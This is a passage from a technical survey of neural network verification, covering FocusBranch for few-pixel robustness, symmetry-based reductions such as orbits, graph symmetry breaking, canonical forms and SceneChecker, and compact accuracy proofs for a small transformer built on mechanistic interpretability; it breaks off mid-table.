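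A region's volume is a poor guide to how tight the bounds on it will be. As the number of pixels grows, the volume of the second shape becomes almost equal to that of the hull, but the shape has sharp corners far outside the box. In the example, if the verifier used this shape alone, the third input could use the whole allowance of two changes. The minimum would then be 3.95 − 2 × 11.55 = −19.15, which is worse than the −12 from the full box.

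The new bounds are usually too loose when used on a whole image. With one changed pixel, they proved 94 of 97 robust cases for one network trained on handwritten digits, but none of 94 for another and none for the networks trained on clothing or colour photographs. Inside CoVerD, they let the verifier prove larger blocks, so it needs fewer of them. On the robust cases in CoVerD's hardest benchmarks, they made CoVerD 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 3.16.

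### FocusBranch

All these tools require every changed pixel to lie inside the block. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this requirement. Its verifier, FocusBranch, works with nodes, each consisting of a set of pixels S, called the focus set, and a number l, called the level. If the attacker may change t pixels, the node covers every change in which at most t − l of the changed pixels lie outside S. When the attacker uses all t changes, at least l of them must therefore be in S. At level t, every changed pixel must be in S, as in CoVerD.

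In their example, the image has eight pixels and the attacker may change four. The node has focus set {1, 3, 7, 8} and level 2. It covers a change to pixels 1, 3, 5 and 6, because only 5 and 6 lie outside the focus set. It doesn't cover a change to pixels 2, 4, 5 and 7, because 2, 4 and 5 lie outside it.

If the bounds fail on a node, FocusBranch splits it in one of two ways:

- If the focus set has more than l pixels, FocusBranch covers it with smaller sets so that every group of l pixels lies in at least one of them. The level stays the same. The example node splits into {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8}, all at level 2.
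- If the focus set has exactly l pixels, FocusBranch adds one more pixel and raises the level by one, with a separate node for every pixel it could add. The node {1, 3} at level 2 splits into six nodes at level 3, which add pixel 2, 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8.

After either split, the new nodes together cover every change that the original node covers. If a change covered by the example node affects at least two pixels of the focus set, one of the smaller sets contains two of them, so at most two of the four changed pixels lie outside that set, as level 2 requires. If the change affects only one pixel of the focus set, some smaller set contains that pixel, and the number of changed pixels outside stays the same. When FocusBranch adds a pixel, a change that affects a pixel outside {1, 3} is covered by the node that adds that pixel, and a change to pixels 1 and 3 alone is covered by all six nodes.

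FocusBranch uses the level when it computes bounds. For the example node, it adds the two largest contributions from the focus set to the two largest from the remaining pixels. If pixels 2, 4, 5 and 6 have the largest contributions in the whole image, the ordinary bound would use all four, even though the node excludes this combination. The node's bound is tighter because it uses pixels 1 and 7 from the focus set and pixels 2 and 4 from the rest.

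Starting at a low level can save a lot of work. With five changes in a 28 × 28 image, a level-2 node fixes the positions of two changed pixels and lets the other three be anywhere. It covers about 79 million sets of five pixels, more than three times as many as a block of 80 pixels. If the bounds succeed for all 306,936 pairs of pixels, the proof is complete. If they fail for some pairs, FocusBranch has to examine a triple only when all three of its pairs failed, because one proved pair covers the triple.

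Low levels don't always work, so FocusBranch first tests random nodes at every level and chooses the starting level with the lowest estimated time. If a single set of t pixels still fails, FocusBranch passes it to the exact solver, as CalZone does. With five changed pixels, FocusBranch used the exact solver in 54 of the 641 cases it proved. In a test on one network, FocusBranch proved 61 of 70 cases, compared with 49 when it could only add pixels and 56 when it could only split by covering designs.

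### Results with five changed pixels

Deng and colleagues tested FocusBranch, CoVerD alone, and CoVerD combined with Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's bounds on images of digits and clothing, with a limit of 30 minutes per image. They excluded images they already knew had a counterexample with five or fewer changed pixels. Each neuron in a fully connected network takes input from the whole previous layer, while a neuron in a convolutional network takes input from only a small patch of it.

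| Networks | Cases | FocusBranch | CoVerD with new bounds | CoVerD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 421 | 367 (87.2%) | 179 (42.5%) | 1 |
| Convolutional | 319 | 274 (85.9%) | 196 (61.4%) | 99 |

FocusBranch's proofs took an average of 75 seconds on fully connected networks and 151 seconds on convolutional ones. Five of the six fully connected networks were trained to resist few-pixel attacks, which generally makes proofs easier. On the sixth, FocusBranch proved 47 of 68 cases and the best earlier tool proved 9.

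FocusBranch's gains on fully connected and convolutional networks have different causes. FocusBranch processes many nodes at once on each graphics processor, which CoVerD cannot do. Deng and colleagues repeated the comparison with all parallel processing turned off, mostly with five and six changed pixels. FocusBranch still led on fully connected networks, with 292 proofs to CoVerD's 197, but fell behind on convolutional networks, with 140 to 155.

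Low levels rarely help on convolutional networks because each early neuron depends on so few pixels. If even one or two changed pixels can be anywhere in the image, the bounds must cover the case where they fall in a neuron's small input patch, where they can have a large effect. FocusBranch therefore almost always starts at the highest level on these networks, where it does essentially the same search as CoVerD with the new bounds.

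Allowing a sixth pixel to change multiplies the number of possible pixel sets by about 130, and FocusBranch's success rate on the same networks fell from 86.6% to 56.8%. Deng and colleagues tested their largest network, with 34,688 neurons, on only three changed pixels. FocusBranch proved eight of nine images robust in at most 52 minutes each.

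## Using symmetry to check one of each set of equivalent inputs

The absolute-value network from the first section gives x and −x the same output, so checking [0, 1] is enough to decide a claim about [−1, 1]. The same applies to any transformation of the input that changes the output in a known way. The verifier checks one input from each set of equivalent inputs, and the result covers the others. This preserves the original claim only if the network has the symmetry exactly and the input region and property are compatible with it.

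### Orbits, invariance and equivariance

A symmetry group is a set of transformations that includes the one that changes nothing, the reverse of each member, and the result of applying any two members in a row. Changing the sign of a number and leaving it unchanged form a group of two. Rotations of a square image by 0, 90, 180, and 270 degrees form a group of four. The reorderings of a list of n items form a group of n! members.

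The orbit of an input is the set of all inputs that the group can turn it into. Under sign changes, the orbit of 0.3 is {0.3, −0.3}, and the orbit of 0 contains only 0. Under reordering, the orbit of (1, 2, 3) contains six lists. The orbit of (1, 1, 2) contains only three, because swapping the two equal entries changes nothing.

Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024), in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, call a function f equivariant if f(rx) = r f(x), and invariant if f(rx) = f(x), for every input x and every transformation r in the group. The maximum of a list is invariant under reordering. Doubling every entry is equivariant, because reordering the input reorders the output in the same way.

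The transformation can act differently on inputs and outputs. In ACAS Xu, changing the signs of both angles gives the mirror image of an encounter. If the previous advisory was "clear of conflict", an equivariant network would swap its left-turn and right-turn scores. The design of these networks doesn't guarantee this, so verification cannot rely on it.

### Why one member of each orbit is enough

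Suppose the property is that f(x) lies in a set S of acceptable outputs for every x in the region X. Three facts about the symmetry must hold:

- The network f is equivariant.
- Transforming any input in X gives another input in X.
- Transforming any acceptable output gives another acceptable output.

Let T be a subset of X that contains at least one member of every orbit in X. If f(t) is acceptable for every t in T, the property holds on all of X. To prove this, take any x in X. Some transformation r maps x to a member of T, so f(rx) is acceptable. Since f(rx) = r f(x), applying the inverse of r to this acceptable output gives f(x), which must therefore be acceptable too.

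Checking one of each set of equivalent inputs can miss violations if the property doesn't respect the symmetry, even when the network does. For example, a network with inputs x₁ and x₂ in [0, 1] and outputs ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁) is equivariant, because swapping the inputs swaps the outputs. If the property is that the first output is at most 0.5, the check succeeds on the half of the square where x₁ ≤ x₂, because the first output is always 0 there. But the property fails at (1, 0), where the first output is 1.

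A verifier can still use the symmetry if it checks every transformed version of the property on T. In this example, it would check that both outputs are at most 0.5 on the half where x₁ ≤ x₂. That check fails at (0, 1), and swapping the inputs gives the counterexample (1, 0).

### Three interchangeable inputs

The output of a DeepSets network, by design, does not depend on the order of its inputs. The network computes ρ(φ(x₁) + φ(x₂) + … + φ(xₙ)), where φ and ρ are smaller networks, as *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) describes. Every input goes through the same φ, so reordering the inputs only reorders the terms of the sum, which does not change its value.

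Suppose such a network has three inputs between 0 and 1, and the verifier cuts each range into ten steps. This gives 1,000 cells, each with three step numbers from 1 to 10. Reordering the inputs reorders the step numbers, so the verifier needs only the cells whose step numbers are in increasing order, with ties allowed:

| Step numbers | All cells | Sorted cells |
|---|---|---|
| All different | 720 | 120 |
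| Exactly two equal | 270 | 90 |
| All equal | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 220 |

There are six orderings, but the number of cells falls by a factor of only 4.5 because not every cell has six versions. A cell with three different step numbers has six, a cell with exactly two equal numbers has three, and a cell on the main diagonal has one. For example, the cell where all three inputs lie in [0, 0.1] contains every reordering of its own points. The verifier could add the condition x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ x₃ inside that cell, but then the region would no longer be a box. On a finer grid, a smaller share of cells have equal step numbers, so the reduction is closer to six. With 100 steps per axis, 171,700 sorted cells replace a million, a factor of 5.8.

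The splitting loop can use the same idea without a fixed grid. It discards any box in which the lower limit on x₁ is above the upper limit on x₂, or the lower limit on x₂ is above the upper limit on x₃, because such a box contains no sorted input.

Dividing the range of each of n interchangeable inputs into k intervals gives (n + k − 1)! / (n! (k − 1)!) sorted cells. If the verifier splits the ranges of ten such inputs in half, it checks 11 cells instead of 1,024, because only the number of inputs in the upper half matters. Most symmetries save far less. A symmetry group cannot reduce the work by a factor greater than its number of transformations, so mirror symmetry, which has two, at best halves the work, however many inputs there are.

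### A ball around one image

Local robustness concerns a small ball around one image, and such a ball is rarely symmetric. Suppose each pixel may change by up to 0.1. Mirroring every image in the ball gives a ball of the same size around the mirrored original. If the original and its mirror image differ by more than 0.2 in at least one pixel, the two balls don't overlap. The first ball then contains no mirrored pairs, so the verifier can't use mirror symmetry to skip any inputs.

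Symmetry can extend a finished proof to more inputs. If a classifier is invariant to a group of transformations and gives the same answer throughout a ball of inputs, it also gives that answer throughout every transformed copy of the ball. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann, 2023) takes this result from earlier work on point clouds, which are lists of points in space such as a laser scanner produces. For a square image, quarter turns and reflections form a group of eight transformations, so one proof can cover eight balls.

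Checking one input from each set of equivalent inputs helps only if the whole set should have the same classification. Schuchardt and colleagues point out that a rotation-invariant measure of similarity does not distinguish a handwritten 6 from a 9. Verifying how a network responds to small rotations is a separate problem, and so is grouping inputs by how the network computes its answer.

### Numbering the nodes of a graph

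A graph neural network takes as input a set of nodes and the links between them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. A program has to number the nodes before it can store the graph, and there are N! ways to number N nodes. The networks considered here produce the same output for every numbering.

Zhang, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing over trained GNNs via symmetry breaking*, searched all molecules of a given size for the one with the best predicted property. Verification can take the same form, because a claim that an output is always positive holds if the smallest output is positive. In both cases, the solver can waste time on the same graph under many different numberings. Symmetry-breaking constraints are extra conditions that rule out most of these numberings. Zhang and colleagues use three:

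1. Node 0 has the lowest value of a score based on the nodes' features.
2. Every other node has a link to a node with a smaller number.
3. For consecutive nodes v and v + 1, starting at node 1, the sorted list of v's neighbours must not come after the list for v + 1 in dictionary order. The comparison ignores any link between the two nodes, and if one list is the beginning of the other, the longer one comes first.

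In a chain of four atoms, B–Z–A–C, where Z is node 0, the other three atoms can be numbered in six ways. If A is 1, B is 2 and C is 3, their neighbour lists are (0, 3), (0) and (1), which are in the required order. If the numbers of A and B are swapped, node 1 has the list (0) and node 2 has (0, 3), which breaks the third condition. The other four numberings break it too, so the solver checks this chain only once.

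The constraints are safe only if they allow at least one numbering of every graph. Otherwise they could remove the best molecule, or in verification the only counterexample. Zhang and colleagues give an algorithm that numbers any graph so that it meets the third condition, and prove that for a connected graph such a numbering also meets the second. The constraints do not remove every duplicate. In one example with six nodes, 4 of the 720 numberings remain. The remaining duplicates slow the search but do not make it unsound.

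For molecules with five atoms, not counting hydrogen, the constraints reduced the number of solutions from 67,020 to 3,003 on a dataset called QM7. The comparison search already used the second condition. Zhang and colleagues then ran the search for the best molecule 50 times for each size, with a limit of ten hours per run. The table gives the results for the faster of their two mathematical formulations, and the times are averages over the runs that finished:

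| Atoms | Second condition only | All three conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 finished, 514 s | 50 finished, 114 s |
| 5 | 50 finished, 6,369 s | 50 finished, 501 s |
| 6 | 10 finished, 21,484 s | 47 finished, 4,700 s |
| 7 | none finished | 49 finished, 10,802 s |
| 8 | none finished | 12 finished, 6,606 s |

General-purpose solvers search for symmetries automatically, but using only the variables and equations. For four atoms, the solver must search about a thousand variables for symmetries, even though the person who wrote the problem knows that the atoms can be numbered in only 24 ways.

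Symmetry breaking suits claims about all graphs of a given size. A region containing only graphs that differ from one numbered graph by a few links usually isn't symmetric, for the same reason that a ball around an image usually isn't. Adding symmetry-breaking constraints could then be unsound, because they might exclude a graph in the region and allow only a renumbered version that lies outside it.

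### Robustness when the output should change

Ordinary robustness requires the output to stay nearly constant when the input changes slightly. This definition is a poor fit for tasks with a symmetry, because equivalent inputs can differ greatly and the correct output may change with the input. For example, renumbering a graph's nodes can change most of the entries in its adjacency matrix, although the graph is the same. And if a network predicts a path from drone footage, the predicted path should turn when the drone turns, so a constant prediction would be wrong.

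Schuchardt and colleagues therefore call a prediction f(x) robust if

distance between f(x) and r⁻¹f(rx′) ≤ δ

for every transformation r and every x′ within a distance ε of x. In other words, change the input slightly, apply any transformation, run the network, undo the transformation on the output, and compare the result with the original output.

The definition covers every input that comes within ε of x after the best possible alignment. For graphs, if the distance counts changed links, the aligned distance is the graph edit distance, and deciding whether two graphs are within a given edit distance is NP-hard. But a verifier doesn't have to compute the aligned distance if the network is equivariant, because then r⁻¹f(rx′) = f(x′), so r disappears from the definition and leaves ordinary robustness. A standard proof about a small ball therefore covers the much larger set. The argument assumes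 that transformations don't change the distance between two inputs.

Such a proof guarantees consistent predictions, but they can still be wrong. The user also has to know that the task itself has the symmetry. If the network is not equivariant, an ordinary robustness proof doesn't establish the stronger property.

Schuchardt and colleagues knew of no earlier method for proving the robustness of rotation-equivariant networks, so they used randomised smoothing, which runs a network on many noisy copies of an input and combines the outputs. The smoothed model stays equivariant if the noise and the rule for combining outputs both respect the symmetry. The guarantees apply to the smoothed model and hold only with high probability, because they come from sampling.

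In one test, a smoothed network predicted the forces on a molecule's atoms. The guaranteed limits on how much its predictions could change were on average 2 to 13 times smaller than its ordinary prediction errors. However, the guarantees only covered atom movements of up to 2 femtometres in total, about 1/50,000 of an ångström, while neighbouring atoms are typically one or two ångströms apart.

### Networks that are only roughly symmetric

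Developers often try to teach a network a symmetry by training it on transformed copies of the data, such as rotated images or reordered lists. According to *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025), a survey of networks for unordered inputs, training on reordered lists encourages a network to become approximately invariant. Approximate invariance is not enough for the proof above, which needs exact equality.

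A network can be nearly symmetric on average and still violate a bound at an input that the reduced check skips. Take a network that computes |x| but adds a triangular spike of height 1 between −0.701 and −0.699, which three ReLUs can produce. Its output is at most 1 on [0, 1], so checking only those inputs would support the claim that it never exceeds 1.5, but at x = −0.7 the output is 1.7. *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) measures asymmetry by the squared difference between f(rx) and r f(x), averaged over data and transformations. For this network, with inputs spread evenly over [−1, 1], that average is about 0.0003.

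*Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* (2025) relates a similar measure to the network's weights. When the part of the weights that breaks the symmetry is small, the error is roughly proportional to the square of that part's size. This is useful for monitoring training, but it describes the error on a dataset and does not bound the worst-case error.

A network that seems symmetric by design may not be symmetric for every input. Convolutional networks apply the same filter at every position in an image, so shifting the image should shift the result, except near the edges, where the filter also covers artificial pixels added outside the image. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks*, found that a small convolutional network passed 85% of their shift tests and failed at these padded edges.

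### Building in the symmetry

The most direct remedy is to use a network whose architecture guarantees the symmetry, such as DeepSets. Dym and colleagues note that each symmetry group needs its own architecture and that many of these architectures require a lot of computation.

Rotation-invariant networks can also be more sensitive to noise. *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (2026) compares ten networks for classifying point clouds in five domains. Rotation had no statistically detectable effect on two of the rotation-invariant designs, RIConv and RIConv++. But in four of the five domains, the rotation-invariant networks were among the least robust to noise. A user who needs robustness to both rotation and noise may therefore find that a network's rotation invariance is easy to prove but that the network is not robust to noise.

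Another option is to run an ordinary network on every transformed copy of the input and average the outputs. The average is exactly invariant for any network. But with three interchangeable inputs, the verifier has to analyse six copies of the network at once, which can add more computation than checking only sorted inputs saves.

### Using a standard form

A program can instead convert each input to a standard form before passing it to the network f, for example by sorting a list of numbers. The combined system computes f(sort(x)), which doesn't depend on the order of the numbers in x even if f does. The verifier then needs to check f only on sorted lists. As with Jia and Rinard's rounding layer, the proof covers only a system that includes the extra step.

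Sorting a list of numbers is continuous, meaning that a small change in the list causes only a small change in the sorted list. But Dym and colleagues prove that some symmetries have no continuous standard form. These include rotations of a list of two or more points in a plane, and reorderings of such a list.

For example, a program could rotate each set of points about the origin so that the first lies on the positive horizontal axis. Suppose the first point is at (0.001, 0) and the second is at (0, 1). The program leaves these points where they are. If the first point moves to (−0.001, 0), the program rotates the set by 180 degrees, which puts the second point at (0, −1). A change of 0.002 in the input therefore moves one of the points that the network receives by 2.

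The reduction is still sound when the map to standard form has a jump. To prove a claim about all sets of points in a symmetric region, the verifier checks every standard form, including those on both sides of the jump. But a small ball around an input near the jump can map to two widely separated regions. The verifier has to check both, and the network may well produce different outputs on them, in which case the system really isn't robust there.

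Dym and colleagues avoid jumps by averaging over several standard forms, with weights that change smoothly with the input. Handling reorderings of ten distinct points in three dimensions takes at most 27 forms. An average with equal weights would need all 3,628,800 orderings to remain continuous.

A standard form can also leave part of the symmetry unresolved. *When and How to Canonize* (2026) considers aligning a point cloud with its principal axes, the directions in which its points are most spread out. Each axis can still point either way, which leaves eight possibilities in three dimensions. A program can use another rule to choose one, or average over all eight. If it ignores the ambiguity, the system isn't guaranteed to be invariant, so the side condition fails.

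### Demanding extra margin

A verifier can also work with a roughly symmetric network if it has a proven limit on the asymmetry. Suppose the property is f(x) > 0, and |f(rx) − f(x)| is at most η for every x in the region and every transformation r. If f is at least m on the smaller set T, it is at least m − η on the whole region, so the property holds if m > η.

For example, the network ReLU(x) + 1.1 ReLU(−x) differs from its mirror image by at most 0.1 on [−1, 1]. Its output is at most 1 on [0, 1] and therefore at most 1.1 on the whole interval, which proves the claim that the output never exceeds 1.5. The faulty network ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(−x) can differ from its mirror image by as much as 1, so the bound on the whole interval rises to 2 and the claim correctly remains unproved.

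To prove such a limit, the verifier must compare two runs of the network. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) joins a network to a copy of itself, which turns the comparison into an ordinary property of one larger network. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) uses additional small networks to describe which inputs to compare and which outputs to allow. Neither paper applies its method to this reduction, but both methods are suitable for it. Invariance is also a natural property to verify for its own sake, and *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) includes it and equivariance under reordering among its example specifications.

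This approach is unlikely to save time for a single property. To compare f(x) with f(rx) for every x in T, the verifier also has to analyse the network on the transformed copy of T, which is the part of the region the approach was meant to avoid checking. The network used for the comparison is also twice as large. The approach is useful mainly when one bound on the asymmetry can be reused for many properties.

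A limit that follows from the network's design is much cheaper. *Learning (Approximately) Equivariant Networks via Constrained Optimization* (2025) builds each layer from an equivariant part plus γ times an unrestricted part. For a network with L layers, it proves that the asymmetry at any input x is at most

2 Σₖ |γₖ| (1 + C/(L − 1) · Σⱼ≠ₖ |γⱼ|)ᴸ⁻¹ B² Mᴸ⁻¹ ‖x‖

Here B and M limit how strongly a layer can magnify its input, C is the larger of B/M and 1, and ‖x‖ is the length of the input. The limit holds for every input and every transformation, and computing it requires no search. With five layers, γ = 0.01 in each, and B = M = 1, the limit is about 0.10‖x‖. With B = M = 2, it rises to about 6.7‖x‖, which is probably too large to be useful.

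### SceneChecker

*SceneChecker* (Sibai, Li and Mitra, 2021) uses symmetry to verify that cars and drones following long routes avoid every fixed obstacle from any starting state in a given region. A controller, which can be a neural network, steers the vehicle along each straight segment of its route. Ordinarily, a reachability tool would compute the states that the vehicle can reach on each segment in turn, and the longest routes in the study have 520 segments.

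A vehicle should behave the same way if the whole scene is shifted or turned. In the terms used above, transforming a path must give the path that the vehicle would take from the transformed starting state along the transformed segment. All segments of equal length are then the same problem in different positions. SceneChecker, the program that Sibai and colleagues built, uses this as follows:

1. Move each segment so that it ends at the origin and lies along the horizontal axis. Group the segments that now coincide.
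2. Move the obstacles near each segment in the same way, and place all the obstacles for a group around its one shared segment. Do the same with the states in which the vehicle can enter the segments.
3. Compute the states that the vehicle can reach on the shared segment. If none of them touches an obstacle, continue with the groups that can follow.
4. If some of them do, split a group in two and start again. If the computation reaches every group without touching an obstacle, report the route as safe.

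Obstacles usually aren't arranged symmetrically, so the property lacks the vehicle's symmetry. The second step therefore checks all the transformed versions of the property together, as in the example with two outputs. This is sound because every real path appears among the paths on a shared segment. But it can cause false alarms, when a vehicle entering from one segment seems to hit an obstacle that belongs to another. Splitting the groups removes these false alarms. In the worst case, every group ends up with one segment, so SceneChecker can verify any route that the same tool could verify without grouping. It reports only "safe" or "unknown", without counterexamples.

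### Making the drone's controller symmetric

The drone's controller is a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons that chooses one of eight commands. Its inputs are the differences between the drone's state and the planned state, so shifting the whole scene doesn't change its choice. This symmetry doesn't extend to rotation, because training doesn't force the network to rotate its commands with the scene.

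In an extended version of the paper, Sibai, Li and Mitra (2020) show how to make the controller symmetric without retraining, by putting its input in a standard form. The new controller turns the drone's state to match the shared segment, runs the original network, and turns the resulting command back. The result applies to the modified controller, so the drone has to fly with that controller, which may send commands outside the original eight.

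Sibai and colleagues tested the modified controller on three routes, using a reachability tool called DryVR. They grouped segments either by shifts alone or by shifts and turns. Where two numbers of groups appear, the second is the number after splitting:

| Segments | DryVR alone | Shifts: groups | Shifts: time | Shifts and turns: groups | Shifts and turns: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 5.22 min | 7 | 1.38 min | 1, then 4 | 3.55 min |
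| 458 | 52.56 min | 7, then 11 | 16.88 min | 1, then 6 | 12.70 min |
| 520 | 61.31 min | 7 | 5.34 min | 1, then 5 | 7.43 min |

SceneChecker's best times were about 4 to 11 times shorter than those of DryVR alone. Using more symmetry did not always help. With shifts and turns, all the segments initially formed one group, but having so many obstacles and entry states around one segment caused false alarms, and SceneChecker had to start again each time it split a group. On the longest route, grouping by shifts alone needed no splits and only 13 reachability computations, which took 1.32 of the total 5.34 minutes.

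These results show a time saving, but they are not guaranteed proofs about the neural controller, because DryVR estimates the reachable states from randomly sampled paths and could miss some. Sibai and colleagues tried tools designed for neural controllers, but one needed up to 30 minutes for four segments and another produced bounds too loose to be useful.

For conventional controllers, SceneChecker also used Flow*, a tool that computes reachable states from the vehicle's equations. On a 520-segment route for a car, grouping by shifts and turns reduced verification time from 61.53 to 4.96 minutes. With more obstacles on the same route, SceneChecker had to split groups ten times, and the time fell only from 60.67 to 31.73 minutes.

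SceneChecker does not check the symmetry the user supplies. Sibai and colleagues verified the symmetry by hand from the equations of motion for each vehicle and controller, but a real vehicle may not satisfy it exactly. For example, a steady wind would preserve the shift symmetry but break the rotational symmetry, because flying into the wind differs from flying with it.

Little research from 2025 or 2026 appears to use input symmetry in neural network verifiers. *Leveraging Equivariances and Symmetries in the Control Barrier Function Synthesis* (2025) applies a closely related idea to control barrier functions, which are used to keep a controlled system within safe states. If the safety constraints and the system's motion share a symmetry, a program can compute such a function on part of the state space and use the symmetry to derive its values on the rest.

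## Grouping inputs by how the network computes its answer

A verifier can also group inputs that no simple transformation connects, if the network uses the same steps to answer all of them. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to find those steps in a network's trained weights. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used such findings to shorten proofs about small networks.

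These proofs concern a finite set of inputs and give a lower bound on accuracy, the share of inputs the network answers correctly. The verifier sorts all the inputs into groups and, for each group, tries to prove that the network answers every input correctly. It counts the inputs in proved groups as correct and all others as wrong. The bound therefore holds unconditionally for the whole input region, but it can be far below the true accuracy.

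### A network that finds the largest token

The network is a very small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Its input is a sequence of four tokens, each a whole number from 0 to 63, and it should output the largest. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible sequences. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these networks from different random starting points, with an average accuracy of 99.92%.

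The network computes a score for each of the 64 possible answers and outputs the answer with the highest score. It has a single attention step, which works as follows:

1. The last token in the sequence, called the query token, determines an attention score for each of the four tokens.
2. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. A token with attention score s gets a weight proportional to eˢ.
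3. Each token contributes to all 64 answer scores, in proportion to its weight. The query token also makes a small direct contribution.

Gross and colleagues found that the attention score rises by about 1.24 each time the token's value increases by one, almost regardless of the query token. Each token therefore gets about e¹·²⁴ ≈ 3.4 times the weight of the token one below it. They also found that each token, except those below about 7, contributes most to the answer equal to itself. The network thus gives most of the weight to the largest token and copies it, and the order of the tokens hardly matters.

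### From every sequence to pure sequences

The brute-force proof runs the network on every sequence, like the enumeration of rounded ACAS Xu inputs. It gives the exact accuracy, but each extra token multiplies the number of runs by 64.

A shorter proof groups sequences that have the same largest token, query token and number of smaller tokens in the other three positions. Suppose the largest token is 50, the query token is 20, and two of the other three positions hold tokens below 50. There are three ways to choose those two positions and 50² ways to fill them, so the group has 7,500 sequences.

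The verifier checks only the pure sequences, in which the two smaller tokens are equal. These are enough because of a bound that Gross and colleagues prove for mixed sequences, in which the two smaller tokens, x and y, differ. For any wrong answer, its score minus the right answer's score lies between the values of that difference for the sequence with two copies of x and the sequence with two copies of y. If the wrong answer scores lower than the right one in both pure sequences, it also scores lower in the mixed one. The verifier accounts for token order by assuming the worst possible effect of position.

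The example group therefore needs 50 checks, one for each possible smaller token. If all 50 succeed, the verifier has proved the network correct on all 7,500 sequences. If only 45 succeed, it has proved this for the 3 × 45² = 6,075 sequences that use only those tokens. It counts the other 1,425 as wrong, even if the network answers some of them correctly.

Across all groups, 178,816 pure cases replace 16.8 million sequences. The verifier also calculates each token's contributions once and reuses them. Gross and colleagues estimate that the number of arithmetic operations falls by a factor of about four million, from 2⁴⁷ to 2²⁵. They call this the cubic proof because the computation it requires grows with the cube of the number of different tokens in the vocabulary. The proof guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%.

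### Treating all much smaller tokens alike

The next proof uses the fact that attention falls quickly as a token's value decreases. In one of the networks, if the largest token had all the weight, the right answer would usually lead by at least 7 points. If a smaller token had all the weight, it could typically put a wrong answer ahead by about 43 points. But a token one below the largest gets only about a third of the largest token's weight, which reduces its effect to about 13 points. The effect is about 1.1 points for a token three below the largest and about 0.3 for a token four below. The verifier therefore has to track a token's exact value only if that value is close to the largest.

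For each group, the verifier chooses a gap g and considers together all tokens at least g below the largest. It combines the most harmful contribution and the highest attention score among these tokens, even if the two come from different tokens. If the right answer still ranks first, the proof covers every sequence made from these tokens. With a largest token of 50 and a gap of 4, one check covers 3 × 47² = 6,627 sequences of the example group.

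Finding good gaps can take longer than the brute-force proof, but the final proof only has to check the chosen values. Most gaps were between 1 and 5. About 6.9% of sequences contain a token too close to the largest, and the verifier counts those sequences as wrong.

This sub-cubic proof guarantees an average accuracy of 70.2%. Much of the loss comes from the dependency problem, as in interval arithmetic. Suppose a total is f(x, y) + g(y, z), and f barely depends on x. If the verifier minimises f and g separately, it may use different values of y in each. Gross and colleagues instead choose a function h(y), such as the average of f over x, and use

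minimum of (f + g) ≥ minimum of (h + g) + minimum of (f − h)

If f = y and g = −y, with y between 0 and 10, then f + g is always 0. Adding their separate minimums gives −10, while choosing h = y gives 0. Without this technique, the proved accuracy would be only 34.9%.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies in all: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 variants of the sub-cubic one. They also trained 604 networks for sequences of 5, 10 and 20 tokens. In this table, v is the size of the vocabulary, k the length of the sequence and d the number of values the network stores for each token, which is 32:

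| Proof | Cost grows as | 4 tokens: operations | 4 tokens: proved accuracy | 20 tokens: operations | 20 tokens: proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | vᵏ⁺¹kd | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2¹⁴⁸ | not feasible |
| Cubic | v³k² | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2²⁹ | 88.4% |
| Sub-cubic | v²k² + v²d | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2²⁴ | 56.1% |

Brute force on 20 tokens would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training the language model GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes. Doubling the vocabulary multiplies the computation by about 8 for the cubic proof, 4 for the sub-cubic proof, and 32 for brute force on four tokens.

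### Why a wrong account cannot make the proof false

An incorrect account of how the network works can lower the proved accuracy but cannot raise it above the true accuracy. Each compact proof combines a theorem about a program with a run of that program on the network's actual weights. The theorem establishes that, for any weights, the number the program computes is at most the true accuracy. It doesn't assume that the network attends to larger tokens. The researchers use their account of the network only to choose the groups and the quantities to bound.

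If a network attended mostly to the smallest token instead, the program would find large weights on the smaller tokens, most checks would fail, and the proved accuracy would drop towards zero. Similarly, a wrong choice of h in the inequality above can give a much looser limit, but the limit is still true because the inequality holds for every h. In the example with f = y and g = −y, the wrong choice h = −y gives a lower limit of −20, while h = y gives 0. A wrongly assumed symmetry, however, can make a proof false.

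### Shorter proofs and looser bounds

An empty proof guarantees an accuracy of at least 0%, and brute force gives the exact accuracy. Between these extremes, shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds because they replaced more of the network's actual behaviour with worst-case assumptions.

For proofs of the same length, the bound was tighter when the account matched the network more closely. The attention scores form a table with a row for each query token and a column for each token it can attend to. A standard decomposition splits this table into simple patterns of decreasing strength. The strongest pattern, in which larger tokens get higher scores, was on average about 620 times as strong as the next. Gross and colleagues found that proved accuracy tended to be higher in networks where this ratio was larger. In the proof type with the clearest trend, the ratio accounted for 41% of the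 variation in the bound.

Across all the proofs, however, those that relied more on an account of how the network works had looser bounds. Gross and colleagues point out that this is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses when the groups are combined. The shortest proofs rely most on such an account and also simplify the network most.

### Small errors that add up

The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. To save work, the verifier can keep the strongest patterns in each matrix and bound the effect of what remains. The remainders look like random noise. In the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, they change the difference between two attention scores by less than 1.85. On the same scale, the scores of neighbouring tokens differ by about 7, so the real effect is small. But proving this cheaply is difficult:

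| Method | Limit on the change |
|---|---|
| Multiply all four remainders exactly | 1.85 |
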